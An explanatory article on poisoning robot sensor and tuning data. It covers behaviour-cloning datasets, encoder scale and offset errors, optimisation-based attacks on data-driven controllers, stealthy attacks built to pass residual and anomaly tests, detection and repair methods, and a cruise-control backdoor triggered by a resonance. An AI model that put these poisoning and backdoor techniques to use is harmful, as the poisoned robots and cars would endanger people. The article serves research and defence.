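# Poisoning of robot sensor data and its effect on learned perception and control

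## How robots learn from sensor data and where the data can be corrupted

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a system learns from so that it learns something wrong. In robotics, these data are mostly recordings of joint angles, camera images, and the accompanying motor commands. Engineers used to write a robot's behaviour as explicit equations of its body and surroundings. Many robots now learn their behaviour from recordings instead, so a person who can change the recordings can change the behaviour. Poisoning may make the robot worse at its task in general, or its effect may stay hidden until a signal chosen by the attacker appears.

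### The path from sensor to movement

A cheap robot arm, the SO-101, is enough to show how data moves from the sensors to the trained model that controls the robot. The arm has five joints and a gripper, and its design is public, with parts that can be 3D-printed. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at about €225 and describes an open-source software library that records data from such arms, trains models on that data and runs the trained models. Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that measures the angle or rotation of a joint or wheel. A camera on a stand records the table.

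To teach a robot arm a task, a person moves a second arm, the leader, by hand. The software reads the leader's joint angles and sends them as commands to the first arm, the follower. Many times a second, a logging program saves a frame to disk, which contains the camera image, the follower's joint angles and the command at that moment. A sample script in *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) saves 30 frames a second for 60 seconds, or 1,800 frames per episode (one recorded attempt at the task). The commands are sensor data too, since they come from the leader's encoders. A false follower angle in the log therefore corrupts the input that the robot learns to act on, and a false leader angle corrupts the output that it learns to produce.

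The library stores joint angles and commands as tables and camera images as video, with accompanying files that mark where each episode starts and ends. These files also hold the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of every channel over the whole dataset. Most policy models use these statistics to rescale their data, which creates another vulnerability. If a model scales by minimum and maximum, one wildly wrong joint angle in a single frame widens the range and compresses the correct readings of that joint into a small part of it. Checking angles against the joint's mechanical limits would catch the error.

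Training turns the recordings into a policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The usual method for demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It looks for the policy π that makes the recorded commands most probable, by minimising

−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

over all frames t, where oₜ is the observation in the frame (image and joint angles) and aₜ is the recorded command. Nothing in the sum separates a true frame from a false one. The number of episodes can also be small. ACT, one of the most popular policy types in the library, can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations, as Cadene and colleagues report, so one bad episode may be 2% of everything the policy learns from.

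During operation, the trained policy receives new images and joint angles and returns commands, often in short sequences. It may run on a separate computer that receives the readings over a network. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic point out in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) that the effect on the robot is the same whether an attacker compromises the sensor or changes its readings in transit.

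### A perception module or a single network

The arm described so far has one network between its sensors and its motors. Khazraei and colleagues call this design end-to-end and contrast it with a modular one. In a modular robot, a neural network estimates a few physical quantities from the camera image, such as the distance to an obstacle or the position within a lane. A conventional feedback controller then computes the command from these estimates and the other sensor readings. Larger systems add a planning layer between the network and the controller, which turns the estimates into a series of waypoints. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes this three-layer arrangement as the usual one in modern robots.

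The choice of design affects what an attacker can falsify and what a defender can check. A modular perception network learns from pairs of images and measured positions. If the position measurement was wrong during recording, a correct image gets a false label, and a controller that works correctly will later steer to the wrong place. But the network outputs a position estimate, which an engineer can compare with an independent measurement. A single network that turns images into commands has no such intermediate estimate, or none that an engineer can easily read. The largest networks of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images, an instruction and often joint readings, and output robot movements. Two that the *LeRobot* library supports, SmolVLA and π₀, have 450 million and 3.5 billion parameters.

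### Feedback, and why one error changes later readings

In both designs, the robot normally measures the result of its last movement and uses this feedback to correct the next one. Capuano and colleagues give the classical form for an arm, in which the controller multiplies the difference between the target and the measured pose by a constant (the gain) and adds the result to the command.

Take one joint at angle x with a target of 90°. At each step the controller moves the joint by a fraction k of the difference between the target and the encoder reading. If the encoder reads b degrees too high, the joint follows

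xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(90 − xₜ − b)

and comes to rest where the bracket is zero, at 90 − b. An encoder that reads 5° too high leaves the joint at 85° while the controller's own figures show a perfect 90°.

A single false reading instead displaces the joint by k·b on one step. Later readings are accurate, but they come from a joint that is in the wrong place. If k is between 0 and 1, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − k, so the arm recovers.

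A policy learned from demonstrations may not recover from an early error. The demonstrations cover the states that a competent person passed through, and the error can bring the robot to a state that the person rarely visited, where another error is more likely (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable both with and without the controller. The growth comes from feedback between the robot's motion and a slightly imperfect copy of the demonstrator. Demonstrations that cover the surrounding states well prevent this growth.

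The same mechanism makes small alterations in training data hard to judge. *DRAP* (2026), a method for robots that learn continually, is based on the observation that a task can fail even when the policy's error at each step stays small. A team that tests a new policy only by comparing its commands with recorded ones could therefore miss a fault that a dozen runs on the real arm would expose. *DRAP* also ranks demonstration samples by how strongly the robot's dynamics would amplify a small deviation at that point. It uses the ranking to protect what the policy has learned, but the ranking would also work for choosing which frames to inspect first.

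Some robots execute commands in sequences, which the policy produces from the sensor readings available at the time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes how the robot then carries out each sequence without using new readings. A false reading therefore distorts the whole sequence if it arrives when the policy is producing it, but may have no effect if it arrives while the robot is carrying it out.

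### Poisoning and run-time interference

If someone causes the 5° encoder error in the example above on purpose, it is run-time interference, which falsifies sensor readings while the robot is working but doesn't change what the robot has already learned. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where poisoning happens at the training stage and "evasion" at the deployment stage. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) express the difference in symbols in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Interference leaves the robot's policy π unchanged but replaces the true state s with a false one, s′, so the robot carries out π(s′), the action that would be right if s′ were the true state. Poisoning changes π itself, and the robot then takes the wrong action even though its sensor readings are correct.

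Sensor interference ends when the attacker stops or an engineer replaces the sensor, though any damage the robot has caused remains. A policy trained on poisoned data stays compromised, even on a robot with working sensors, until someone finds and removes the bad data and retrains the policy.

The two are harder to separate once a robot learns from its own log, as many now do. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several such systems. QT-Opt, a grasping system, collected more than 580,000 attempts with seven arms, and a further 28,000 grasps by the learned policy then raised its success on unseen objects from 87% to 96%. Sirius learns from the logs of robots already in service, including the moments when a human operator took over. The dataset of *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) combines 600 human demonstrations with 3,118 recorded runs by trained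 policies, and one copy is formatted for training a reward model, a network that scores robot behaviour. None of these works tests what happens if an attacker falsifies the readings during the recorded runs.

Suppose an encoder reads 5° too high all day, and the logger stores the false angles with the policy's commands. Training a new policy to copy those commands does little harm, because the old policy computed them from the same false angles. Corrections from an operator are more harmful. If the joint should stop at 90°, the false reading makes it stop at 85°. An operator who sees this will push it to 90°, where the encoder reads 95°, and a policy retrained on the log learns to stop at a reading of 95°. When the encoder is accurate again the next day, the robot overshoots by 5°. False success labels can have a similar effect. QT-Opt judged each grasp by comparing camera images of the bin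 before and after, so a falsified image could cause a failed grasp to be labeled a success and train the robot to repeat it.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking the sensors before anyone labels an episode's outcome, because a dropped cup and a frozen camera both produce a failed episode, but only the first contains anything worth learning. This safeguard is meant for accidental corruption, but it also helps against deliberate poisoning. They also recommend that the log record the policy's proposed command separately from the one the robot executed, and mark who was in control. In the example, if the operator's corrections all pointed the same way, that would be a reason to test the encoder before training on them. A check that looks only for frozen or missing signals would miss a steady 5° offset.

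### Rate, size, distribution and entry point

Four terms describe a poisoning attack. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. The poison size is how far an altered value lies from the true one, for instance 5° on a joint angle. The poison distribution is how the alterations are spread over the data: a constant offset, a growing drift, random noise, or a few chosen points. The entry point is where the false data enter.

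On the SO-101, the first possible entry point is the sensor. An attacker who corrupts it changes both the recording and the robot's motion, and a person guiding the arm may notice or, worse, compensate. If the attacker corrupts the logger instead, the arm moves correctly and only the recording is false. An attacker who poisons a shared dataset needs no access to the victim's robot at all. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the *LeRobot* format, and users can stream these for training without downloading them in full. The last entry point is a data generator, a program that makes new training examples out of old ones. MimicGen, which Gao and colleagues describe, produced over 50,000 demonstrations from about 200 human ones, although it keeps only those that succeed in simulation.

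The rate causes the most confusion of the four terms because papers count different things. The table compares three ways to poison a dataset of 100 episodes with 300 frames each (30,000 frames in all) and six joint angles per frame.

| What the attacker alters | Share of joint angles | Share of frames | Share of episodes touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of one episode | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All joint angles in one frame of every episode | 0.33% | 0.33% | 100% |
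| One joint's angle, in every frame | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

The second poisoning is a third as large as the first when measured in frames, but a hundred times as large when measured in episodes. Both measures are valid, but a figure in one can't be compared directly with a figure in the other. The proportion changes again during training if the policy uses data from several moments at once. In an example from Capuano and colleagues, each training sample contains the current camera image and those from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier. If the second poisoning alters one camera image in the middle of every episode, each altered image enters three samples, and 0.33% of frames becomes 1% of samples, the same as for one wholly altered episode. Developers who mix several datasets also draw on some more often than others, so a small poisoned dataset can make up a larger share of the training samples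 than of the stored frames.

A poison rate therefore needs a unit, whether single values, frames or whole episodes. The number of affected episodes also matters because it determines whether a reviewer can remove the poison by discarding a few recordings. Deleting one episode is enough in the first row of the table, but in the other two rows every episode is poisoned.

### General failure and backdoors

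Some poisoning makes a policy worse in general. NIST classes this with attacks on availability, which stop the system from doing its job for anyone. A natural way to measure the damage is to compare the policy's success rate, the share of trials without a trigger in which the robot completes its task, with that of the same policy trained on clean data. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding such damage, though it may not reveal that it was deliberate.

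A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be an object in view of the camera or a certain configuration of the joints. NIST notes that backdoors are unusual because the attacker must normally control some of the training data and also some of the input at deployment. Controlling the input is much harder when the robot works in a locked factory cell than when it works among the public.

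*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for a successful backdoor. The poisoned policy must perform about as well as a normally trained one when the trigger is absent, and as badly as possible when it is present. The third condition is that a normally trained policy should hardly react to the trigger. If that policy fails as well, the trigger is exploiting a weakness that existed without the poisoning.

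Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires two figures. The success rate, again from trials without the trigger, shows how well the backdoor is hidden. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the attacker's aim is met, and it depends heavily on that aim. Some papers count any failure of the task. Others require a specific movement, such as opening the gripper at the wrong moment, which rarely happens by chance. Task failure is much more common. In *Rollout then Recycle*, 2,288 of the 3,118 policy runs (73.4%) failed without any attack. An attack that aimed at any failure would have scored 73% on those runs even if it had no effect. A high attack success rate that counts any failure is therefore meaningful only when compared with the failure rate of a clean policy given the same trigger.

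### Origins

Poisoning research began in computer security. NIST traces the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In 2019, Ma and colleagues applied poisoning to control. They attacked learners that estimate a model of the world from a fixed batch of recordings and then compute the best policy for that model. In one experiment, the data consisted of 400 recorded steps from a simulated vehicle. They changed only the recorded rewards, which score how good each step was, and left the positions, velocities and commands intact. The vehicle then drove close to a destination they had chosen. The changes had a combined magnitude of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

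In the same year, Kiourti and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The networks they attacked played six Atari games. Attacks that aimed at a specific action required only adding a small visual mark to 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) and manipulating the rewards for those states. The attacker intervened during training, which someone who edits a finished recording cannot do. The percentage is also low in large part because the training was so long. In a robot dataset of 30,000 frames, 20,000 altered frames would be two thirds of the data.

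## Encoder errors in the data used to tune a controller

An encoder that reads 5° too high while a robot is working leaves the joint 5° from its target. If the encoder is wrong while engineers record data to tune the controller, some kinds of error do no harm, but others produce a controller that drives the joint further from its target at every step, even with a new encoder.

Engineers often tune a controller from data in two stages. They first send the machine a series of test commands, record its positions, and fit an equation that predicts the next position from the current position and the command. They then calculate the controller from this equation. Direct methods calculate the controller from the same recordings without fitting an equation.

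### A scale error in one joint

Consider a joint whose position x, in degrees, should stay at zero. It obeys

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ

where u is the command. Without commands, any displacement grows by 20% per step, much as an upright arm topples if nothing holds it. The engineer knows neither coefficient and fits

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ

by least squares, which means choosing the a and b that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Correct readings give a = 1.2 and b = 1. The controller then applies u = −Kx with the gain K = a/b = 1.2. This cancels the motion and brings the joint to zero in one step.

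Now suppose that the encoder multiplies every position by (1 + g) during the recording, so that g = −0.1 means readings 10% too low. A wrong setting for the number of encoder counts per revolution would do this by accident. The fit then minimises

Σ[(1+g)xₜ₊₁ − a(1+g)xₜ − buₜ]² = (1+g)² Σ[xₜ₊₁ − axₜ − (b/(1+g))uₜ]²

The sum on the right is the original fitting problem with b/(1+g) in place of b. The fitted a is therefore still 1.2, and the fitted b is (1 + g) times its correct value. The scale error does not affect a because position appears on both sides of the equation. But a command that moved the joint by 10° appears to have moved it by only 9°, so the motor looks weaker than it is.

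The gain becomes K = 1.2/(1+g). If the encoder reads correctly once the robot is working, the joint follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − [1.2/(1+g)]xₜ = [1.2g/(1+g)]xₜ

The loop is stable when the last bracket is between −1 and 1. The bracket equals −1 when g = −1/2.2 (readings about 45% too low) and 1 when g = 5 (readings six times the true value).

| Recorded position as a share of the true one | Fitted b | Gain K | Factor that multiplies the position at each step |
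|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 1.71 | −0.51 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 600% | 6.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The limits are so unequal because the two errors cause different failures. Readings that are too low make the controller push too hard, and above a gain of 2.2 each correction overshoots by more than the displacement it was meant to remove. Readings that are too high make the controller push too gently, which is dangerous only when the push is too weak to stop the joint from toppling. A joint that stays where it is without commands (a = 1) has no upper limit, and its lower limit is 50%.

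If the same scale error persists while the robot is working, it cancels out. The controller receives (1 + g)x, multiplies it by −1.2/(1 + g) and sends the correct command, −1.2x. A badly scaled encoder can therefore go unnoticed until a technician replaces it with an accurate one, which makes the arm unstable. An attacker who falsifies the readings only during tuning produces the same mismatch on purpose.

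### Offsets and drift

A constant offset is much less harmful. If the recorded position x̃ is always c degrees too high, substituting x = x̃ − c into the joint's equation gives

x̃ₜ₊₁ = 1.2x̃ₜ + uₜ − 0.2c

The extra term is the same at every step. If the fitted equation includes an intercept, a constant estimated by least squares along with a and b, the intercept is −0.2c, and a, b and the gain are all correct. With an accurate encoder, a controller that also compensates for the false intercept will hold the joint at 0.2c, or 1° for an offset of 5°.

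Without an intercept, least squares has to account for the extra term by changing the coefficients. In a large set of short recordings where the true positions average zero and the commands are random, b stays correct and a falls to

1.2 − 0.2c²/(v + c²)

where v is the variance of the true positions. However large the offset, a stays between 1.0 and 1.2, and the finished loop keeps at most a fifth of any displacement from one step to the next. The joint settles more slowly but remains stable.

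An offset that grows by c degrees per step leaves a different remainder:

x̃ₜ₊₁ = 1.2x̃ₜ + uₜ + c − 0.2ct

An intercept can absorb c and the average of the last term, but not the term's growth over time. Because the recorded position also rises over time, the fit attributes part of this growth to position and misestimates a. The damage is again limited, since a steady drift can only pull a towards 1, and the engineer can remove the effect by adding time as a third variable. A drift that multiplies by a fixed factor at each step has no such limit, because it pulls a towards that factor. The loop becomes unstable above 2.2, although an error that more than doubles at every step would be hard to overlook.

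### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker need not keep to a simple pattern and can alter each reading by a different amount. Finding the most damaging alterations is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. At the inner level, the designer's procedure turns a dataset D′ into the controller that fits it best, K(D′). At the outer level, the attacker looks for the D′ whose controller does the most harm on the real machine, while keeping D′ close to the true data D:

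maximise harm(K(D′)), subject to ‖D′ − D‖ ≤ δ

The attack is difficult because the altered readings affect the controller only through the designer's fit. If the fit is a smooth problem with a single minimum, calculus gives an equation for that minimum. The attacker can use this equation in place of the fitting problem to calculate how far a small change in each reading would move the controller.

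Ma and colleagues start with the policy they want the robot to learn and look for the smallest change to the training data that produces it, which they call policy poisoning. Their simulated vehicle learned a linear quadratic regulator, the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. On clean data it steered to the origin. The poisoned rewards left the feedback gains almost unchanged but added a constant push of 1.35 in one direction. Since the gain on position in that direction was −1.35, the two cancelled one unit from the origin, which was the attacker's destination. The attacker can only choose a policy that is optimal for some regulator of this type.

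Altering the recorded signals can do more than move the destination. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, attacked a direct method called virtual reference feedback tuning. In this method, the designer specifies how the finished system should respond to a target signal. The recorded output is then used to calculate the target signal that would have produced it if the finished system already existed. The difference between this imaginary target and the output is the error that the future controller would have received. The controller parameters are fitted by least squares to turn this error into the recorded command as closely as possible.

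The test machine was a simulated flexible transmission with 512 recorded samples. The attacker could alter every sample (a poison rate of up to 100% of single values), but only by a limited amount. With random test commands, altering the commands by up to 20% of their overall magnitude and the outputs by up to 5.7% made 88.9% of 512 simulated loops unstable. Random noise of the same 20% on the commands did little damage, so the harm came from how the alterations were chosen rather than from their size.

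When the attacker altered only the outputs, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable. However, the effect of false sensor readings depends on the tuning method. Russo and Proutiere also attacked a direct method published by De Persis and Tesi in 2019. In preliminary results, output alterations with a limit of 0.001 were enough to make the loop unstable.

The same experiments leave it unclear which test commands are safest. Varied commands should help the designer, because Russo and Proutiere prove a bound on the change in the controller parameters that tightens as the recorded signals become more informative. Yet the combination of 20% and 5.7% destabilised only 1.56% of the loops when the test command was a short pulse, compared with 88.9% for random commands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attack was designed to produce a poor match with the clean data rather than instability.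 With smaller alterations to the outputs, up to 47.1% of the loops failed when the pulse was used.

### Replacing the recorded positions

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) describes the attack closest to a falsified encoder log. The attacker alters only the recorded states, which for a robot would be positions and velocities. The attacker looks for a fictitious machine that resembles the real one but for which the controller the attacker wants would be optimal, then replaces the recorded states with that machine's response to the recorded commands. A designer who fits a model to the altered log gets an accurate model of the fictitious machine and calculates the attacker's controller from it.

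In a random system with four state variables, the attack produced almost exactly the intended controller. One gain that would have been 4.69 on clean data became 9.22, against a target of 9.36, and the system took much longer to settle. Results were more mixed for a car's active suspension, where the attacker wanted a controller suited to a spring stiffness of 2,000 N/m instead of the real 16,000. The gain on the car body's position moved from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the target of −1.74, but the gain on the wheel's position only rose from 30.5 to 30.8, against a target of 32.1. The car settled slightly more slowly than before.

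An engineer could also find a flaw in the fictitious suspension without statistics, by comparing the logged positions with the logged velocities. A position must change at exactly the rate given by the velocity, but in the poisoned dynamics the wheel's position changes at 1.06 times its velocity, so the comparison would show a mismatch of about 6%.

### Attacks that need no model of the machine

King and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the designer's full procedure and has the complete dataset before the designer uses it. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, Anand (2025) instead places the attacker on the wireless link between the machine and its control centre. While the operator collects training data, the attacker overhears the commands and replaces the readings with those of an invented machine. Anand designs this machine to be stable under a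 controller that makes the real one unstable. The attacker does not need equations for the real machine, but needs some knowledge of it to choose a suitably bad controller. Overheard data could supply that knowledge.

The operator uses De Persis and Tesi's method, which has many valid solutions. The attack makes the unstable controller one of them, but the method may return a different one. Anand's operator also has an alarm, which compares the overall magnitude of the readings with that of the commands. The attacker can get past any threshold by making the invented machine respond more weakly. In an example with three state variables and 16 samples, the false readings stayed in the same range as the true ones.

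A second attack by Anand makes the controller worse without necessarily making it unstable. In three rounds of optimisation, it raised the H2 cost, a measure of how strongly random disturbances affect the machine, from 61.7 to 244.5. However, the attacker needs the true recordings to calculate the attack.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not depend on which controller the designer gets. The poisoned data look like recordings of a machine with a + δ in place of a and the same b. For any gain K the designer chooses, the design software calculates that the loop multiplies the position by a + δ − bK at each step. The real factor is a − bK, which is lower by δ. A competent designer keeps the calculated factor between −1 and 1, so if δ is at least 2 or at most −2, the real factor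 is always outside that range.

The same argument applies to each mode of motion in a machine with several variables. Digge and colleagues prove that 2 is the exact limit for this kind of shift, because some of the designer's possible gains would still work under a smaller one. A controller that cancels the motion in one step has a reported factor of zero, so a shift of only 1 stops the joint from settling.

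In a test of the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and 15 recorded samples, the design software reported a stable loop, but every mode of the actual loop was unstable. The attack still worked with moderate measurement noise, though more noise required a larger shift.

It is debatable how hard such an attack would be to detect. Digge and colleagues argue that it is hard because the false readings form a consistent trajectory. But the alterations are large, and in the reactor test they grew exponentially, so the poisoned recording differed visibly from the true one after a few steps. Machines that settle on their own without control also allow a simple check. All their modes have factors below 1 in magnitude, and a shift of 2 or more in either direction pushes all of these factors above 1 in magnitude. The poisoned data therefore describe a machine that is unstable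 without control, which anyone who has watched the real one come to rest can recognise as false.

A simpler version of the attack targets data stored as pairs of "before" and "after" states and alters only the "after" states. If the pairs come from one continuous recording, most states appear twice, once in each role. The attack makes the two copies differ, which one line of code can detect by comparing them.

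The attackers in these works need different things:

| Attack | Data altered | What the attacker must know or have |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Recorded rewards | The dataset and the learner's algorithm |
| Russo and Proutiere | Recorded commands and outputs | The dataset and the designer's optimisation problem |
| King and colleagues | Recorded states | The dataset and the designer's full procedure |
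| Anand, unstable controller | Readings in transit | The commands as they pass, a gain that is unstable on the real machine, and the alarm threshold |
| Digge and colleagues | Stored states | The recorded states and commands only |

The first trial run, which a cautious engineer does at limited power, will usually expose an unstable controller. It may not expose a poorly tuned controller or one with a hidden fault, such as the resonance that the BADControl attack introduces into a cruise controller.

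### What statistical tests can find

Even small alterations can be easy to notice, because each false reading enters the fit twice, first as the position the equation should predict and one step later as the position it predicts from. In the one-joint example, where the equation multiplies the previous position by 1.2, a single reading that is 5° too high produces a prediction error of +5° and then one of −6°, a pattern that ordinary disturbances to the joint don't produce.

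Russo (2023), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, uses a statistical test for correlation between successive residuals, the prediction errors that remain after the fit. Another test compares the variance of the residuals with the machine's known noise level, since alterations that are independent of the noise make the residuals larger on average.

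A third test, the F-test, checks for falsified commands by measuring how much the commands improve the prediction. In Russo's example, the attacker replaces the recorded commands with new random numbers from the same distribution. Nobody could detect the change from the commands alone, but the new commands are unrelated to the motion, so the fitted b tends to zero. With 1,000 samples, the F-statistic was 233 on the clean data and 0.15 on the poisoned data.

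Russo then tried attacks that were limited only in size, on 200 samples from a system with four state variables. The residual test detected them even when the limit was tight, so keeping the alterations small does not necessarily hide them.

An attacker who knows the tests can make the attack harder to detect. Russo added limits on the change in the residual variance, in the F-statistic and in the correlations over 25 time steps, and applied the new attack to 500 samples. With every limit at 5%, the largest singular value of the error in the fitted matrix A (the equivalent of a for several variables) averaged about 2, and the test statistics looked normal. This attack is more complex, because the attacker needs the complete dataset and has to choose 2,504 numbers at once.

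The scale error shows why the tests should also look for unusually small residuals. Halving the readings also halves the residuals and cuts their variance to a quarter. An alarm that responds only to large residuals would miss the error. Russo's variance test has both an upper and a lower limit, so it would detect it if the engineer knows the true noise level.

In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) work out which distortions would leave a residual test unaffected. Their anomaly score is the smallest noise-weighted sum of squared residuals that any plausible model of the machine can achieve. They consider all attacks that multiply the readings by a matrix and add an offset, both of which may change over time. Among these, only a fixed matrix with no offset can keep the score the same for every possible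 recording, and that matrix must also preserve the noise statistics and turn plausible models into other plausible models.

For a single joint, the only distortion that passes is a reversed sign, as if the encoder were mounted backwards. The fitted b becomes −1 and the gain −1.2, so the real loop multiplies the position by 2.4 at every step. With several variables, the attacker can also mix the readings with one another. On a simulated benchmark, an attack by Tsuboi and colleagues multiplied the fastest-growing motion by 2.674 at every step while the score stayed practically at zero. An earlier method that altered the data by a similar amount reached a factor of 1.234 and raised the score to about 22,100.

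Their attacker must know far more than Anand's attacker or Digge and colleagues' attacker, including the true equations of the machine, the noise level, the design method and the alarm. This knowledge lets the attacker prepare the distortion in advance and apply it to each reading as it arrives. The result also assumes that the designer does not already know how commands affect the machine. An engineer who knows that a positive command turns the joint in the positive direction would notice the reversed sign immediately.

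### Limits of detection, and protection

Some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary. When the joint with b = 1 is recorded at half its true readings, the recording is identical to a correct one of another joint that has b = 0.5 and starts half as far from zero, so no test can tell the two apart from the data alone.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove this in general for machines with several sensors, where an attacker can rewrite the stored data of some of them. Unprotected data can't improve a worst-case guarantee, even if the designer knows how many sensors are affected, because an attack could explain anything the data seem to show. The designer also can't guarantee a safety limit on a quantity whose recordings are unprotected, so Shinohara and colleagues conclude that the recordings from every sensor channel with a hard safety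 limit should be kept in protected storage. They assume an omniscient attacker, which they admit is unrealistic. In practice, a known gear ratio or a single measurement by hand can rule out many false explanations.

The commands are the easiest data to protect, since the designer chose them and can keep a copy. Russo and Proutiere recommend checking them strictly, which would have prevented almost all the instability in their tests on virtual reference feedback tuning. For the sensor readings, Russo suggests encryption or watermarking, which embeds a secret pattern in the data that tampering would disturb.

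Anand proposes a defence against constant offsets that relies only on the choice of test commands. The method of De Persis and Tesi fails if one recorded signal is a weighted sum of the others, and an operator who has used varied commands can take such a failure as a sign of tampering. Anand derives a condition under which a constant offset never causes this failure, and advises operators to choose commands that violate the condition. The protection is limited because, even then, only one size of offset makes the method fail, and the attacker can choose any other.

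Shinohara and colleagues propose Secure DeePC, a method that tries to repair the poisoned data. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans each movement by combining pieces of recorded trajectories. At first the controller uses only the protected recordings and adds small random movements to its commands. Meanwhile, it measures how the readings of the unprotected sensors depend on the commands and the protected sensors. Once these measurements are varied enough, it uses this relationship to reconstruct what the unprotected sensors should have recorded during tuning. The controller identifies the poison by comparing the reconstruction with the stored data, then switches to the repaired dataset.

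In theory, the reconstruction is exact except for a short stretch at the start of the recording, if the machine is linear and noise-free and the protected sensors can determine its full state. Until the switch, the controller can't enforce limits on the unprotected quantities. The repair also relies on accurate readings while the robot is working. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks that falsify both the stored data and the live readings to future research.

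## A cruise controller with a hidden resonance

An unstable controller usually fails its first trial run, so an attacker who wants to make a car crash on the road needs one that passes its tests and fails on demand. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues produced such a controller in *BADControl* (2026) by altering tuning data. They attacked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, and lane keeping, which steers it along the middle of its lane. The poisoned cruise controller follows other cars safely until the traffic ahead speeds up and slows down at one particular rhythm. It then reacts to each change too strongly and too late, until the car hits the one in front.

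Burbano and colleagues believe theirs is the first backdoor with a physical trigger in a low-level controller, the simple feedback rule that turns a planned distance or position into throttle, brake and steering commands. Earlier backdoors were in neural networks, which have far more parameters to hide a fault in. A PID controller, one of the two types they attacked, has only three parameters, called gains. It multiplies the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change each by its own gain, then adds the results.

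### Frequency response

Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls regularly by 1 m/s. If the following car and its controller behave linearly, its speed soon rises and falls at the same rhythm, but with a delay and by a different amount. If that amount is 2 m/s, the gain at this frequency is 2. The frequency response consists of the gain and the delay at every frequency, and the H∞ norm ("H-infinity norm") is the highest gain in it:

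‖G‖∞ = max over ω of σ(G(ω))

Here ω is the frequency, and σ is the gain for the worst combination of inputs if there are several.

Engineers usually express gains in decibels (dB), which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A gain of 0 dB leaves an oscillation at its original size, 6 dB doubles it, and 7.96 dB makes it about 2.5 times as large.

Two invented cars show how a controller can be stable and still have a dangerous gain. If v is the following car's speed and L the leader's, both measured at regular time steps, the cars obey

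Car A: vₜ₊₁ = 0.866vₜ − 0.25vₜ₋₁ + 0.384Lₜ

Car B: vₜ₊₁ = 1.559vₜ − 0.81vₜ₋₁ + 0.251Lₜ

The coefficients in each equation add up to 1, so both cars match a leader that drives at a constant speed. Both are also stable. Once the leader's speed stops changing, any leftover oscillation shrinks at every step, to 50% of its previous size in car A and to 90% in car B.

| Time for one full rise and fall of the leader's speed | Gain of car A | Gain of car B |
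|---|---|---|
| 120 steps | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 12 steps | 0.89 | 2.63 |
| 4 steps | 0.34 | 0.16 |

When the leader's speed changes slowly, cars A and B look the same. When it oscillates with a period of 12 steps, car B's speed varies about three times as much as car A's. Most of car B's previous oscillation remains when the next push comes, so the effects add up, as they do when someone pushes a swing in time. If 99% of the oscillation remained after each step, the gain would be about 27, and the car would still be stable.

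Burbano and colleagues chose resonance after ruling out other properties. An attacker who maximises the error in following distance gets a controller that drives badly from the start, and engineers will discard it. Instability has the same drawback, and nobody can switch it on and off once the car is on the road. A resonance has little effect until someone supplies the right frequency. Engineers normally keep a controller's H∞ norm low to make it robust, but the attack uses the same calculation to raise it.

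### The limits on the alterations

The attacker starts with the recorded commands and measurements that the manufacturer will use to tune the controller. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attacker could reach this data through the data loggers in a fleet of test cars, or through an outside supplier or shared repository. The manufacturer tunes the PID controllers with virtual reference feedback tuning, a direct method that Russo and Proutiere attacked in 2021. It tunes the other controllers, which are linear quadratic regulators (LQR), with another direct method.

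The attack is again a two-level optimisation, but the harm to maximise is now the H∞ norm of the finished loop. Three constraints apply:

- No value may change by more than a fixed amount, ε.
- Only a fixed share of the values, α, may change at all.
- The finished loop must be stable.

The algorithm first estimates how much a small change in each recorded value would raise the peak gain, and selects the values with the most influence. It then alters those values in small steps, recalculating the controller after each step. If a step makes the loop unstable, the algorithm stops and returns the last stable version.

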